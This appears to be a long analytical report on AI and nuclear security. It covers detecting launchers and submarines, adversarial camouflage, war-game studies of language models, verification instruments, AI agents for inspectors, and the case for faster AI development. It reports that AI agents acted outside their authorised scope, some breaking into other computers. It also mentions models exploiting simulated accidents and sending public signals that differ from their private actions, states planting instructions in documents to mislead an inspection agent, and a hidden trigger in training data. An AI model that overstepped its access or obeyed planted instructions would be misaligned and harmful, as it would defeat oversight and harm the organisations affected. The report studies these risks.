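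Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, explained how this might work in a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers charity. The United States probably has more satellite images and intercepted signals than its analysts can examine. China shows its launchers in parades, and a program trained on images of them could shrink the area to search, and therefore to bomb, by orders of magnitude. Software could also search for submarines by combining sonar, measurements of how a steel hull disturbs the magnetic field, and radar images of any faint wakes on the surface.

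Winter-Levy and Lalwani nevertheless expect deterrence to survive. Seawater blocks radar and most other electromagnetic signals, so navies rely mainly on sound to find submarines, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide underwater. A network to track them would need an enormous number of underwater drones, most of which have little endurance. The defender can also play recordings of a submarine through underwater loudspeakers as decoys. Winter-Levy cites the analyst Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain a reliable means of retaliation for at least 20 years.

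An attacker must also destroy nearly everything at once. If it has a probability *p* of finding and destroying each of *n* targets, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that none survives is *p*<sup>*n*</sup>. For 100 launchers and a *p* of 99%, this is

0.99<sup>100</sup> ≈ 0.37.

The attacker would more likely than not face retaliation, and a single submarine may carry as many as 200 warheads. Nobody can rehearse such an attack on the real targets, so a president would have to trust a system that had never been used in one.

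This argument is weaker for small arsenals. Britain keeps all its nuclear weapons on submarines and may have only one on patrol, so a 90% chance of destroying that submarine would be a 90% chance of preventing retaliation from the sea. The chances of destroying each submarine may also not be independent, since a breakthrough that exposes one could expose others of the same design. This nearly happened between the 1960s and the 1980s, when the US Navy was good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic.

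Published estimates suggest that the US and Russia, which have the two largest arsenals, would each have many warheads left to retaliate with after a first strike. Rethink Priorities' *Would US and Russian nuclear forces survive a first strike* estimated in 2019 that about 990 to 1,500 American warheads and 450 to 1,240 Russian ones would survive. It does not account for later advances in AI.

Morić accepts that it may soon be possible to locate mobile launchers, but he argues in his slides that this would not be enough to defeat them. The attacker would need more than one warhead for each launcher, and would have to hit silos, bombers, submarines and command posts at the same time. He concludes that the United States does not have enough weapons to do this, and that even a small chance of retaliation is enough to deter an attack. He expects greater transparency to reduce worst-case guesses,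 and sees miscalculation as the greatest danger.

The two sides disagree less than they seem to. Sceptics mostly focus on the attacker, and they make a good case that it could not be confident of success. But a defender may fear the technology long before an attacker would trust it. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* therefore treats beliefs about technical progress, as well as the progress itself, as a cause of risk. Winter-Levy and Lalwani also think an arms race is more likely than a successful first strike.

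### Fooling the detector

The defender's cheapest tools are old ones, such as nets over roads, tunnels and decoys. Suppose that a country has 100 launchers and 900 decoys, and that the attacker's program recognises 95% of the launchers but also accepts 10% of the decoys. It flags

95 + 90 = 185

targets and misses 5 launchers. At 16 warheads per target, the attacker would need 2,960, almost twice as many as New START allowed either country to deploy.

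Camouflage can also exploit the way neural networks work. A designer starts with a random pattern, pastes it onto pictures of an aircraft and measures how confident a detector is that it sees one. A program then adjusts the colours to lower the average confidence,

min<sub>δ</sub> E[*S*(*x*, δ)],

where δ is the pattern, *x* a picture and *S* the detector's score. The average covers many angles and kinds of light, so that the pattern still works when someone prints it. In 2020 Ajaya Adhikari, Richard den Hollander and colleagues showed with digitally altered aerial images that a patch covering only a small part of an aircraft could hide all of it from a detector. In 2022 Andrew Du and colleagues printed such patterns, placed them on or near real cars, and found that a detector working on overhead images performed much worse.

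People can often spot these patterns easily, and a pattern made to fool a camera may not affect a radar image. The patterns are most dangerous when no analyst checks the images the software has rejected. A state could also mislead the software in advance by showing its launchers in one paint scheme for years, then using another in a war.

Fabricated images cause the opposite error. In 2021 Bo Zhao and colleagues used a neural network to make satellite images of the American city of Tacoma look like Seattle or Beijing. A forger could add missile launchers to an image of a forest road. Governments with their own satellites could check, but a fake that spreads in public during a crisis may put leaders under pressure before the check is finished. Morić notes that even genuine commercial images can put leaders under pressure, because they make it harder to strike a quiet deal and save face.

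The contest between finding and hiding also affects countries that do not yet have nuclear weapons. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, model whether a secret weapons programme would escape detection. They give the technology that helps such programmes a score *P* and the technology that detects them a score *D*, and calculate the hider's advantage as

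advantage = *P* − *D*.

*P* starts at 20 and grows along a curve that levels off at 120. *D* starts at 50 and rises in occasional jumps, because governments have usually improved detection only after a crisis. Once *P* overtakes *D*, nearly all new secret programmes go undetected. In the basic model, countries attempt 0.05 programmes a year, and at least 10% are always found. The expected number that escape detection over ten years is therefore close to

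0.05 × 0.9 × years in which hiding is ahead.

If *P* doubles about every three years at first, hiding is ahead for a little under four of the ten years, and the result is 0.17. If it doubles every seven months, hiding moves ahead after about one year, and the result is 0.40. Large early investments in detection reduce the 0.17 almost to zero, but the 0.40 only to 0.39.

Allison and Herzog present this model as an aid to thinking, not a forecast. The scores are not in measured units, and the fastest growth rate is based on general progress in AI, which may not make enriching uranium much easier. In the model, AI also helps hiders continuously while detectors improve only in steps, so the hiders' advantage in the fastest case largely results from these assumptions. The model does not cover tracking launchers or submarines.

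### The false alarm of 1983

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched one missile, and then four more. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, told his superiors it was a false alarm, although he could not be sure. He reasoned that a real attack would begin with far more than five missiles, and ground radars had not confirmed the launches. The satellites had mistaken sunlight reflected from high clouds for the glow of rocket engines.

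Better data could have prevented the alarm. A satellite looking from another angle would probably not have seen the same reflection, and Soviet engineers later added a check from a second angle. If two satellites each raise a false alarm on one night in 1,000, and their errors are independent, both will do so on the same night about once in 2,700 years.

A neural network might have done no better than the Soviet software. The reflection came from a rare alignment of the sun, the clouds and the satellite, so the network's training data would probably have included nothing like it. If the network had nevertheless output a 99% probability of attack, Petrov might have found it harder to trust his own doubts.

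Faster analysis of missile warnings can help or harm, depending on how a country uses the time it saves. A land-based missile takes about 30 minutes to fly between Russia and the United States. If software cut the time to analyse a warning from ten minutes to two, leaders would have eight more minutes to check it or telephone the other side. They would lose that benefit if the military planned to respond eight minutes sooner.

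American nuclear forces already use AI. In March 2026 their commander called it "now integral" to his command's mission, mainly for analysing large streams of data, according to the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026). Chris McGuire, a former American official, says in ChinaTalk's *Nukes and AI* that AI belongs throughout nuclear command and communications and will greatly improve early warning, as long as only the president can decide on a launch. Erin Dumbacher argues in Foreign Affairs that people must also stay in control of early warning until engineers can prevent AI systems from inventing patterns or accepting faked data. Her condition is safer, because a president with sole control over a launch still depends on the warning system's reports.

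Experiments on automation bias support some caution. In a 2024 paper in *International Studies Quarterly*, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn reported an experiment in which 9,000 adults in nine countries identified aircraft, sometimes with advice from a person or an AI system. People with very little knowledge of AI tended to distrust it slightly. Those with a little more were the most likely to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among the most knowledgeable. The participants were members of the public without a missile officer's training, so the study is better evidence about who needs training than about how often a real crew would rely too much on AI.

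### Language models in nuclear war games

Commanders may also ask a language model what to do. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and then chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match.

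In these games, the opponent de-escalated after only 25% of 268 nuclear threats and attacks, and no model ever chose to give in or withdraw. When there was no time limit, GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost every game, but when there was one, it escalated sharply and won 75% of its games.

Payne also simulated accidents by having the program occasionally replace a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one. The program told only that model, so the opponent could not distinguish an accident from a deliberate attack. Accidents happened in 86% of the games, and some models exploited their own to seem unpredictable. A real leader whose side had such an accident would want to explain it as quickly as possible.

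The games had winners and no human players, so they do not show that the models are more aggressive than human leaders would be. A 2024 study by Max Lamparth and colleagues provides some evidence that they are. In a simulated conflict between the United States and China, language models could be more aggressive than national security experts.

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tested a wider range of models on single decisions. Experts wrote 151 scenarios, 76 of them about escalation, and the decision-maker's country varied. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 responses. In the escalation scenarios, models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 8% (ERNIE) to 23% (GLM) of their answers, and most of these were threats. Gemini chose nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of its answers, but it was also the most likely to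 choose no escalation.

All five runs gave the same answer to only 43% of the escalation prompts. A commander who asked once would see a confident recommendation and not know that asking again might produce a different one. Seven of the eight models chose nuclear options most often when advising North Korea. Since the scenarios have no agreed right answers and the models had to pick from a fixed list, the benchmark measures inconsistency much better than it measures bad judgement.

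### What governments have promised

In its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States promised to keep a human in the loop for all actions "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Britain and France made similar commitments that year. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi jointly affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Pranay Vaddi, who worked on arms control at the White House, told ChinaTalk that the joint statement was simpler and narrower than the American policy, and that he would not call it an agreement. The joint statement does not mention the early warnings or advice that the decision would be based on.

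According to Jensen and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except Israel and North Korea has made some commitment to human control. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026) reports that these seven states have not agreed on what human control means and have no way to hold each other to it. Checking would be difficult because satellites can photograph launchers but not the software that advises their commanders. Nuclear command is also becoming harder to separate from other systems. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* notes that the Pentagon's plan to link its forces through AI-assisted networks includes nuclear command and communications.

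The Arms Control Association's *Emerging Technologies and the NPT* (2026) records that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty failed to address AI and nuclear weapons at their 2026 review conference. In July, a group of Nobel laureates, technologists and nuclear experts issued an appeal from Rome against reckless use of AI in nuclear operations, but the Shenzhen declaration in November did not mention the subject.

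Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, proposes that the nuclear powers make a formal, ideally binding, commitment to human control. He also wants technical talks on automatic barriers that would stop AI systems from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. His suggestion that governments give up plans for prompt retaliation may matter more, because a leader who doesn't have to respond within minutes has time to find out that a warning is false.

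## Who must build, test and act on these systems for them to work?

When UNEP reports a methane leak, the gas company can send someone to inspect the valve, so it has little need to help build the detector. A government accused of presenting a fake warhead can't settle the matter as easily, because opening the warhead would reveal its design. The harder it is to check an instrument's result by other means, the more both sides need to help build and test the instrument. Governments must also decide how much doubt they can accept in the results, and give someone the means to respond when a tool finds a problem.

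### Building equipment with a rival

Before inspectors can use an instrument in a weapons plant, the host must certify that it is safe and will not give away secrets. The inspectors must also authenticate it, which means checking that it works as agreed and that nobody has altered it. These checks conflict because each side wants to be the last to handle the equipment.

From 1996 to 2002 the United States, Russia and the IAEA worked on this problem in the Trilateral Initiative, which aimed to let the IAEA monitor plutonium that the two countries had removed from their weapons programmes. *Verification Is Possible* (Mayhew, 2021) describes the dispute over who should supply the equipment. If the IAEA supplied it, American or Russian experts would examine it by methods they would not disclose. They might reject it without giving a reason, or never return it. If they accepted it, the IAEA would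 have to make sure that they had not tampered with it. The three parties eventually agreed to design, build, test and authenticate the equipment together.

Their instrument, the AVNG, was meant to check three things about a closed container: whether it held plutonium, whether the plutonium was weapons-grade, and whether there was more than an agreed amount. Inspectors would see only a green or red light for each. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) explains how the design protected both sides. The software was stored in memory that nobody could rewrite, and the computers had no hard drives. If anyone opened the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate circuit cut the power, which erased the data. The measuring equipment received no signal indicating whether an object was secret. Inspectors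 could therefore watch it measure a harmless sample, with all the data on display, and expect it to work the same way on a secret one.

Britain, which has nuclear weapons, and Norway, which does not, began a similar project in 2007. Norway and the United Kingdom's *The United Kingdom-Norway initiative* (2010) describes exercises in which they swapped roles, with Norwegian officials playing a country dismantling a bomb and British officials playing the inspectors. The teams used radioactive cobalt in place of plutonium, which let them discuss every technical detail freely, according to the UK government's *UK arms control verification programme*.

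The two countries agreed on one design for a radiation detector with an information barrier, and each built a prototype. Before a measurement, the inspectors could ask the host to replace any module and then examine the one removed, so a host who had tampered with a module could not be sure it would stay in the detector. But the teams only simulated certifying and authenticating the equipment, so the exercises did not test the hardest step.

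A further exercise at a British weapons site in 2010 went less smoothly. For security reasons, the hosts withheld the building plans and would not explain how the containers were made. The inspectors could not judge whether the hosts might fake the radiation measurement, and they never settled on a way to inspect the site. The partners later wrote two versions of the detector's software to find out which was easier to authenticate. One was in a language that people can read fairly easily, and the other was in instructions close to those the processor runs. The partners still regarded the detector as a research tool in their 2015 paper, *The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative*.

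### Sharing a neural network

Reading a neural network's weights doesn't reveal how it will behave, so two rivals would have to control how it comes into being. They could proceed as follows:

1. Both sides contribute training data, and each examines what the other has supplied.
2. Each side trains the network on its own computers, with the same data, program and random starting weights. The two results should be identical. Even the order in which the computers add numbers has to match, because rounding errors depend on it.
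3. They fix the weights and calculate a cryptographic hash, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single weight.
4. They test the network together, and each side also tries it on cases it has prepared in secret.
5. Each side keeps one copy. During an inspection, both copies process the same reading, and a disagreement shows that something is wrong with a copy or with the computer running it.

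Two matching copies can still share a flaw, such as a trigger that one side hid in the training data. Substitute materials would be less useful here than they were to Britain and Norway, because a network trained on cobalt might fail on plutonium.

The two sides could lock the network in a computer that both guard, so that the host can't practise with fakes on its own copy. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes small computing clusters of this kind for checking agreements on AI, though many of the technologies it describes do not exist yet. The drawback is that neither side could then check the network at home. For warheads, where a successful fake could defeat the whole treaty, the locked computer still seems the better choice.

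The main objection to joint development is that it takes too long. The Trilateral Initiative lasted six years, and by the time its technical work was ready, the American and Russian governments had lost interest. Mayhew thinks calling it a feasibility study made it too easy to abandon. Scientists from both countries continued the work and demonstrated a working prototype in 2009. Mayhew concludes that laboratories should cooperate even when no treaty is expected, so that the equipment exists when governments want it.

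In *Depoliticising AI within the NPT Review Process*, Alvira (2025) suggests starting with AI for IAEA safeguards because it is less contentious than AI in nuclear command. She acknowledges the worry that another disputed subject could make it even harder for Non-Proliferation Treaty members to agree. The members failed to address AI and nuclear weapons at all at their 2026 conference, so laboratories look like a more promising place to start than diplomatic meetings.

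Satellite monitoring needs much less of this joint work. Each country can search its own images with its own software, and if it finds a violation it can show the other side the photograph.

### Who sets the test

A developer who knows the test cases can adjust the model until it passes, even without meaning to cheat. The people who choose the cases should therefore be independent of the developer and keep the cases secret. Under a treaty, both governments have an interest in the result, so each could supply half the cases in a sealed file and open it only after the model has answered. Once the developers have seen those cases, the next test needs new ones.

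The test cases should also come from places that are not in the training data. Suppose a developer has footage from five nuclear power stations. If she picks test images at random from all five, the model will already have been trained on images from the same stations. She should instead train on four stations, test on the fifth, and repeat until she has tested on every station. Inspectors who plan to use the model at a sixth station should pay more attention to the worst of the five results than to the average.

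Even this may be impossible when the objects are secret. The AVNG's designers knew that inspectors could calibrate it only with unclassified plutonium, which might be quite unlike the objects in storage. That was defensible because plutonium-239 emits gamma rays of the same energies wherever it is. A neural network that has learned its own way to recognise a warhead may not rely on any such constant property, so good results on unclassified samples are weak evidence that it will work on secret objects.

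A test should also reproduce the conditions of real use. Langner and colleagues report that two American prototypes developed intermittent faults only in the mode for secret objects, when diagnostic information was switched off, and that engineers spent a long time looking for the causes. The team also worked on a device that imitates the signals from a radiation detector, so that inspectors could test the electronics without relying on the host's samples. Inspectors could similarly test camera software by feeding it staged footage at unannounced times.

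The model must be tested again after every change, even one its developers consider an improvement. Britain and Norway measured real plutonium at Dounreay in Scotland in 2012, with Euratom inspectors watching. They then modified the detector to make it more accurate and tested it again in 2014 on a different set of plutonium samples. A new test is also needed when a camera is moved or a new type of fuel cask is introduced.

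Some changes go unnoticed, so inspectors must also test the model on a schedule. Suppose they run 50 staged cases each time and withdraw the model if it misses six or more. A model that still detects 95% of events would fail this test about 4% of the time. If its detection rate had dropped to 80%, it would fail about 95% of the time. The test would often miss a smaller decline.

If a model broke down the day after a quarterly test, nobody would find out until the IAEA's three-month target for detecting a diversion of used fuel had almost passed. Monthly tests would leave more time to react, although frequent testing costs money and a plant operator may object to repeated staged events. Inspectors should also keep the original footage so they can review it again if they find that the model was faulty.

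### Three inspections or seven

Even after the most thorough test, someone must decide how many missed events are acceptable. The United States and the Soviet Union faced this decision in 1963 while negotiating a ban on all nuclear tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so the United States wanted inspectors to visit the sites of suspicious tremors. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, offered up to three visits a year and regarded any more as spying. The United States had suggested 20 in 1960 and reduced this to seven by February 1963, according to TIME's *Test Ban Chronology*.

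A misunderstanding made the dispute worse. The American negotiator Arthur Dean had discussed the number of inspections informally with a Soviet deputy foreign minister, without an interpreter. The State Department's *Summary of Print Volume VII* records that the Soviets believed he had offered two to four, while Dean insisted he had said eight to ten. Officials in Washington also disagreed among themselves about how many were necessary.

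The two sides exchanged technical information at ten meetings in January 1963, where the Soviet delegation handed over a list of 73 seismic stations and both sides supplied measurements of background noise at possible monitoring sites (State Department's *Editorial Note*). This did not settle the number of inspections, and in July Khrushchev withdrew his offer to allow any. The treaty signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground tests, the only ones that would have required inspections.

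A simple calculation shows why seismology alone could not decide between three and seven. In 1958 experts had discussed a network that would leave some tremors unexplained each year. Soviet estimates put the number at 20 and American estimates at 100, according to Richards and Zavales (1996), in *Seismological Methods for Monitoring a CTBT*. If one of those tremors were a secret test and inspectors chose their visits at random, the chance of visiting the right place would be:

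| Unexplained tremors a year | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15% | 35% |
| 100 | 3% | 7% |

Real inspectors would do better, because they would choose the most suspicious tremors. But the larger question is what chance of discovery would be enough to deter a test. If *q* is the chance that inspectors expose it, *G* what the government gains from an undiscovered test, and *L* what it loses if exposed, cheating does not pay when

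*qL* > (1 − *q*)*G*.

At 15%, the loss must be almost six times the gain, and at 35% almost twice the gain. Leaders have to judge how much a rival government values a secret test and how much it fears exposure, because no instrument can measure either. They also have to judge how much spying they will tolerate in return.

Better technology can make a compromise easier, but whether a given capability is acceptable remains, in the words of Richards and Zavales, "ultimately a political question". They write that doubts about seismology did much to prevent the ban. They also find that by the late 1960s seismologists had reached the standard Washington had wanted in 1963, although nobody had built the proposed network. Governments still carried out more than 1,500 underground tests in the three decades after the talks.

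The same applies to warheads. Persbo and Bjorningstad point out that inspectors could prove a warhead genuine only by opening it and comparing it with a clear guide, which no owner would allow. A government that insists on certainty therefore rules out an agreement.

Better analysis can make agreement harder. Daley argues in War on the Rocks, an American defence publication, that software which is better at finding violations is also better at extracting secrets from harmless data. Daley is writing about the monitoring of large AI computing centres, but footage from a nuclear fuel store raises the same problem, since it could show when the guards change shift or how often the crane breaks down. A host must consider what a rival's software could extract from the recordings in ten years' time, and may therefore allow fewer cameras.

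Daley's remedy is to separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, and to let the host check what the inspectors collect, keep and pass on. The British-Norwegian detector came close to this, because it deleted its readings as soon as it had shown a green or red light. But if inspectors later found a fault in the detector, they would have no readings to re-examine. The two sides would therefore have to decide in advance which data are harmless enough to keep.

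### The duty to respond

Countries that name an official to receive methane alerts reply to them far more often, but that official also needs money, legal authority and a duty to act. Without that duty, an official who fears blame may find it safest to ignore a warning, just as grid engineers avoid new software that might get them into trouble. The official needs money to send someone to the site, and legal authority because a company or government can otherwise ignore the official's letter.

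A national regulator can have the power to demand a gas company's records, set a deadline for repairs, and fine the company for missing it. The company may appeal to a court, but it has no vote on the regulator's decision.

Nobody has this kind of power over two nuclear-armed states. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) distinguishes the IAEA's checks on civilian nuclear activities inside a state from arms control, where the parties judge each other's behaviour. They usually do this through a consultative commission, in which officials from both sides raise complaints and look for a solution. New START had one, which Mayhew described in 2021 as the only official forum where the United States and Russia still discussed arms control. Russia called off the session planned for November 2022, and the United States could not compel it to attend.

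A commission can work well while both sides want the treaty to survive. In the 1970s the Soviet Union complained to the SALT commission that large shelters over American missile silos blocked its satellites' view. The United States eventually made the shelters much smaller, as the State Department reported in 1978. Because the talks were private, the United States could do so without admitting a violation.

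An international body with the powers of a regulator would solve the problem of refusal, but powerful states resist creating one. In 1961 Soviet negotiators rejected a single administrator for the test-ban monitoring system and demanded a board of three. Khrushchev complained that the American plan would subject his country's defence programme "to the will of a third party".

For AI agreements, Daley proposes something between the two. A technical secretariat, run jointly by the parties, would examine the evidence and request access to suspicious sites. The parties would agree beforehand what counts as a serious breach and what the consequences would be, so that a party caught in one could not then bargain over the rules.

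Fixed consequences are dangerous if the alarm is false. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement. But an accused state could block the decision if it were one of those parties, and states may refuse to join an agreement that denies them a vote when they are accused. For nuclear weapons, a sensible compromise would be to require the secretariat to start investigating within a set number of days of an alarm and report its findings, but leave the response, including any penalty, to governments.

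Such a body also needs money that the states under inspection cannot easily withdraw. One unofficial estimate put the cost of verification under the Trilateral Initiative at $10 million a year, but the parties never agreed on an official figure. In 1999 the IAEA's director general listed several ways to pay for verification, including voluntary donations and the agency's regular budget, and stressed that the funding must be reliable and predictable. Donations are the riskiest choice, because a state could weaken the inspectors by stopping its donations.

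Even a body with a clear duty and legal authority depends on access, as the IAEA's exclusion from Iran's bombed sites shows.

### General-purpose AI agents

An AI agent is a general-purpose model that carries out a task in many steps, using tools such as web searches, other programs and e-mail. It could do work that no narrow model can, such as comparing a country's nuclear declarations with trade records, satellite images and news reports in a dozen languages, and listing every inconsistency for a safeguards analyst. It would not need thousands of labelled examples first, so it could help with new or rare problems. At UNEP, an agent could work out who owns a leaking well, write to the company in its own language, and send a reminder every week.

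This flexibility makes agents much harder to test. Inspectors can test a cask detector on footage of casks, but no set of cases covers everything an agent might read or do. The supplier may also replace the underlying model every few months, which would make earlier tests outdated. And a state with something to hide could plant instructions for the agent in a public document, perhaps telling it to treat a certain company as harmless.

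An agent with access to other systems can also do harm directly. In 2026 the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that some of their agents had acted outside their authorised scope, in some cases by breaking into other organisations' computers. Small risks add up over a long task. If each of 50 steps carried a 1% chance of an unauthorised action, the chance of at least one would be

1 − 0.99<sup>50</sup> ≈ 0.39.

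The 1% is only an illustration, and nobody knows the real figure for inspection work.

Banning agents altogether would also have drawbacks, because analysts cannot read everything that might matter, and governments that hide nuclear programmes will use whatever tools they like. The safer course is to let agents search but not act. An agent could work on a copy of the data, on an offline computer, and attach the original document to every claim so that an analyst can check it. It would be unable to change records, send messages or operate equipment. People would still draw the conclusions, as the IAEA already requires for safeguards. Where a narrow model can do the job, inspectors should prefer it, because they can test it properly.

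These limits can be looser where mistakes do little harm. UNEP could reasonably let an agent send routine messages, since a reminder sent to the wrong gas company only wastes someone's time. An agent that controls a power grid needs tighter limits because it could black out a city before anyone had time to stop it.

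## Do these benefits justify developing AI faster?

Some people expect AI to become far more capable than humans, and hope it will then prevent nuclear war and stop climate change. If they are right, each year without such AI is another chance for a disaster it might have prevented. In his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, listed "fixing the climate" among the triumphs that AI would eventually make commonplace. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, told a conference in Washington the same year that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than constrain AI.

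AI that powerful could also cause a catastrophe, for example if its developers lost control of it. Waiting would give them more time to make it safe. The case for hurrying therefore depends on how much danger from climate change and nuclear weapons builds up during the wait, and how much safer AI becomes in that time.

### Risks that accumulate and risks run once

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risks from step risks. A state risk lasts as long as the world stays in a dangerous condition, so the total risk grows each year. *State vs. step risk* gives the example of a large asteroid, which is more likely to hit the Earth by 2030 than by 2029. The world faces a step risk only once, when it goes through a particular transition. Nuclear war is a state risk, while the creation of superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly outperforms people in nearly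 every field, is a step risk. The argument for developing AI faster is that a successful transition to superintelligence could end many state risks.

In 2014, Bostrom did not think these benefits justified developing AI faster. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of part of his book, he judged the state risks of a world without advanced AI to be low compared with the step risk of creating it. He accepted that faster development looks better to someone who cares only about people alive today, because advanced technology might save them from dying.

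A step can also create a new state risk. The United States built the first atomic bombs in 1945, and the danger of nuclear war has continued since. If more groups became able to build dangerous AI each year, AI would add a lasting risk and might not end the old ones.

### The cost of a ten-year delay

Suppose that a nuclear catastrophe has a probability *b* each year and that advanced AI would remove a share *s* of this risk. Waiting *T* years for the AI then adds a risk of

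1 − (1 − *sb*)<sup>*T*</sup> ≈ *sbT*.

If *b* is 0.1% and AI would remove all of the nuclear risk, a ten-year delay adds about one percentage point of nuclear risk. The delay reduces overall risk only if it lowers the chance of an AI catastrophe by more than that, for example from 10% to below 9%. If AI would remove only a tenth of the nuclear risk, the delay needs to lower the chance of an AI catastrophe by only about 0.1 percentage points.

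The lower threshold seems more realistic. AI might make early warning more reliable or help negotiators find a compromise. To remove all the risk, it would have to stop governments from using weapons they control, and many people fear AI with that much power.

Estimates of both risks vary widely, partly because they measure different things. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe (human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential) over a century at 1 in 1,000 for nuclear war, 1 in 1,000 for climate change, and 1 in 10 for AI. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, Ezra Karger, Philip Tetlock and colleagues asked specialists in each risk, and "superforecasters" with a record of accurate predictions, how likely human extinction was by 2100 and, separately, how likely a disaster that kills at least a tenth of humanity was.

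The table spreads each nuclear risk estimate evenly over time. Assuming AI would end all nuclear risk, the last column shows how much of the AI risk a ten-year delay must remove to be worthwhile.

| Estimate | Nuclear risk over ten years | AI risk this century | Share of AI risk to remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe | 0.01% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Specialists, extinction | 0.07% | 3% | 2% |
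| Superforecasters, extinction | 0.01% | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Specialists, a tenth of humanity dies | 1.0% | 12% | 9% |
| Superforecasters, a tenth of humanity dies | 0.5% | 2.1% | 24% |

Only the last row gives much support to developing AI faster, and its 24% falls to 2.4% if AI would remove only a tenth of the nuclear risk. All these figures are judgements, because nobody can check them by counting past extinctions.

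*How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) makes a similar comparison using Ord's figures. It puts the combined state risks, including nuclear war, climate change and natural disasters, at about 0.003% a year. It also assumes that superintelligence built in 2022 would have had a 50% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and that each further year of safety research lowers this by about one percentage point. Both of these AI figures are guesses, but delay would still reduce the overall risk if the research achieved only a hundredth as much.

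A better argument for developing AI faster is based on the existential risks from other new technologies, especially engineered pandemics. Ord's estimates of these risks add up to about 8% this century, close to his estimate for AI. If superintelligence arrived before these dangers and went well, it could help the world survive them. But hurrying would leave less time to make the AI safe, which could cancel the benefit.

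Delaying AI development is also dangerous. Computer chips keep getting cheaper, so a long delay could let many small groups build superintelligence, including some with no safety staff.

### When waiting stops paying

*A simple model of AGI deployment risk* asks how safe AI should be before anyone launches it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do most of the mental work people do. Let λ be the yearly background risk that AI would end, and *a* the rate at which safety work shrinks the risk of launching it. Humanity's chance of survival is highest if the launch happens when the risk of launching has fallen to

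*r* = λ / (λ + *a*).

With a background risk of 0.1% a year and safety work that removes a tenth of the remaining AI risk each year, *r* is about 1%. If the AI risk starts at Ord's 10%, developers should wait about 22 years for it to fall to *r*. If AI would remove only a tenth of the background risk, they should wait about 44 years, until the risk of launching is 0.1%.

A government that fears for its own survival might accept far more danger. If it puts its risk of destruction in a nuclear war at 1% a year, the highest risk from AI it would accept rises to about 9%. Suppose launching AI carries a 12% risk and researchers publish a technique that lowers this to 8%. The government would now launch at once, although the world as a whole would be safer if it waited. Reducing nuclear tension through ordinary diplomacy would lower the government's threshold and make waiting less risky for everyone.

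### The case for people alive today

Bostrom (2026) makes a stronger case for speed in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* by counting only the interests of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and he expects superintelligence to cure diseases and reverse ageing.

In his simplest model, people have 40 years left on average, and successful AI would raise this to 1,400. If *x* is the chance that launching AI immediately kills everyone, life expectancy rises when

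(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which is true for any *x* below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%. These figures compare launching now with never launching. When Bostrom lets safety improve over time, the best delay is usually no more than a few years, though it can be much longer if the initial risk is very high and safety improves slowly. For many of the cases he considers, developers should reach AGI quickly and then pause briefly before full deployment, because they can learn most about safety by testing the real system. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

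Nearly all of this benefit comes from medicine. With 40 years left on average, people in the model die at a rate of 2.5% a year. Suppose that AI cured nothing but ended a 0.1% yearly risk of a nuclear war that would kill everyone. The death rate would fall to 2.4%, and the acceptable risk from launching AI would be

1 − 2.4/2.5 = 4%,

compared with 97% before. Someone can therefore accept Bostrom's whole argument and still find little reason to hurry for the sake of nuclear safety.

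In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects that Bostrom ignores future generations and never asks whether people consent to the risk. Haggstrom would require a solid majority of the world's population to agree. Bostrom acknowledges that he has left future people for later work, but including them could reverse his conclusion, because a 20-year delay would do later generations little harm, whereas extinction would prevent them from ever living.

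### Small tools and political obstacles

Most of the tools that already help with climate change and nuclear safeguards are small and specialised, so slowing the development of the largest general models would barely affect this work. Faster development could even harm this work, since technology firms already outbid utilities for data scientists.

Many of the remaining obstacles are political. Most methane alerts still go unanswered, and New START expired although both countries knew how to verify compliance. Bostrom suggests that superintelligence could advise leaders on the consequences of their decisions and help coordinate efforts to avoid war. This might work where governments want an agreement but can't find acceptable terms. It would be much less useful when a government prefers to have more weapons.

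### Promises as a reason to postpone cuts

The hope of a future solution can also weaken efforts to cut emissions now. Suppose a government expects AI to deliver cheap clean energy in ten years, and so postpones cutting carbon dioxide emissions by 100 million tonnes a year until then. Even if the technology arrives on time, the delay will have added a billion tonnes of carbon dioxide to the atmosphere.

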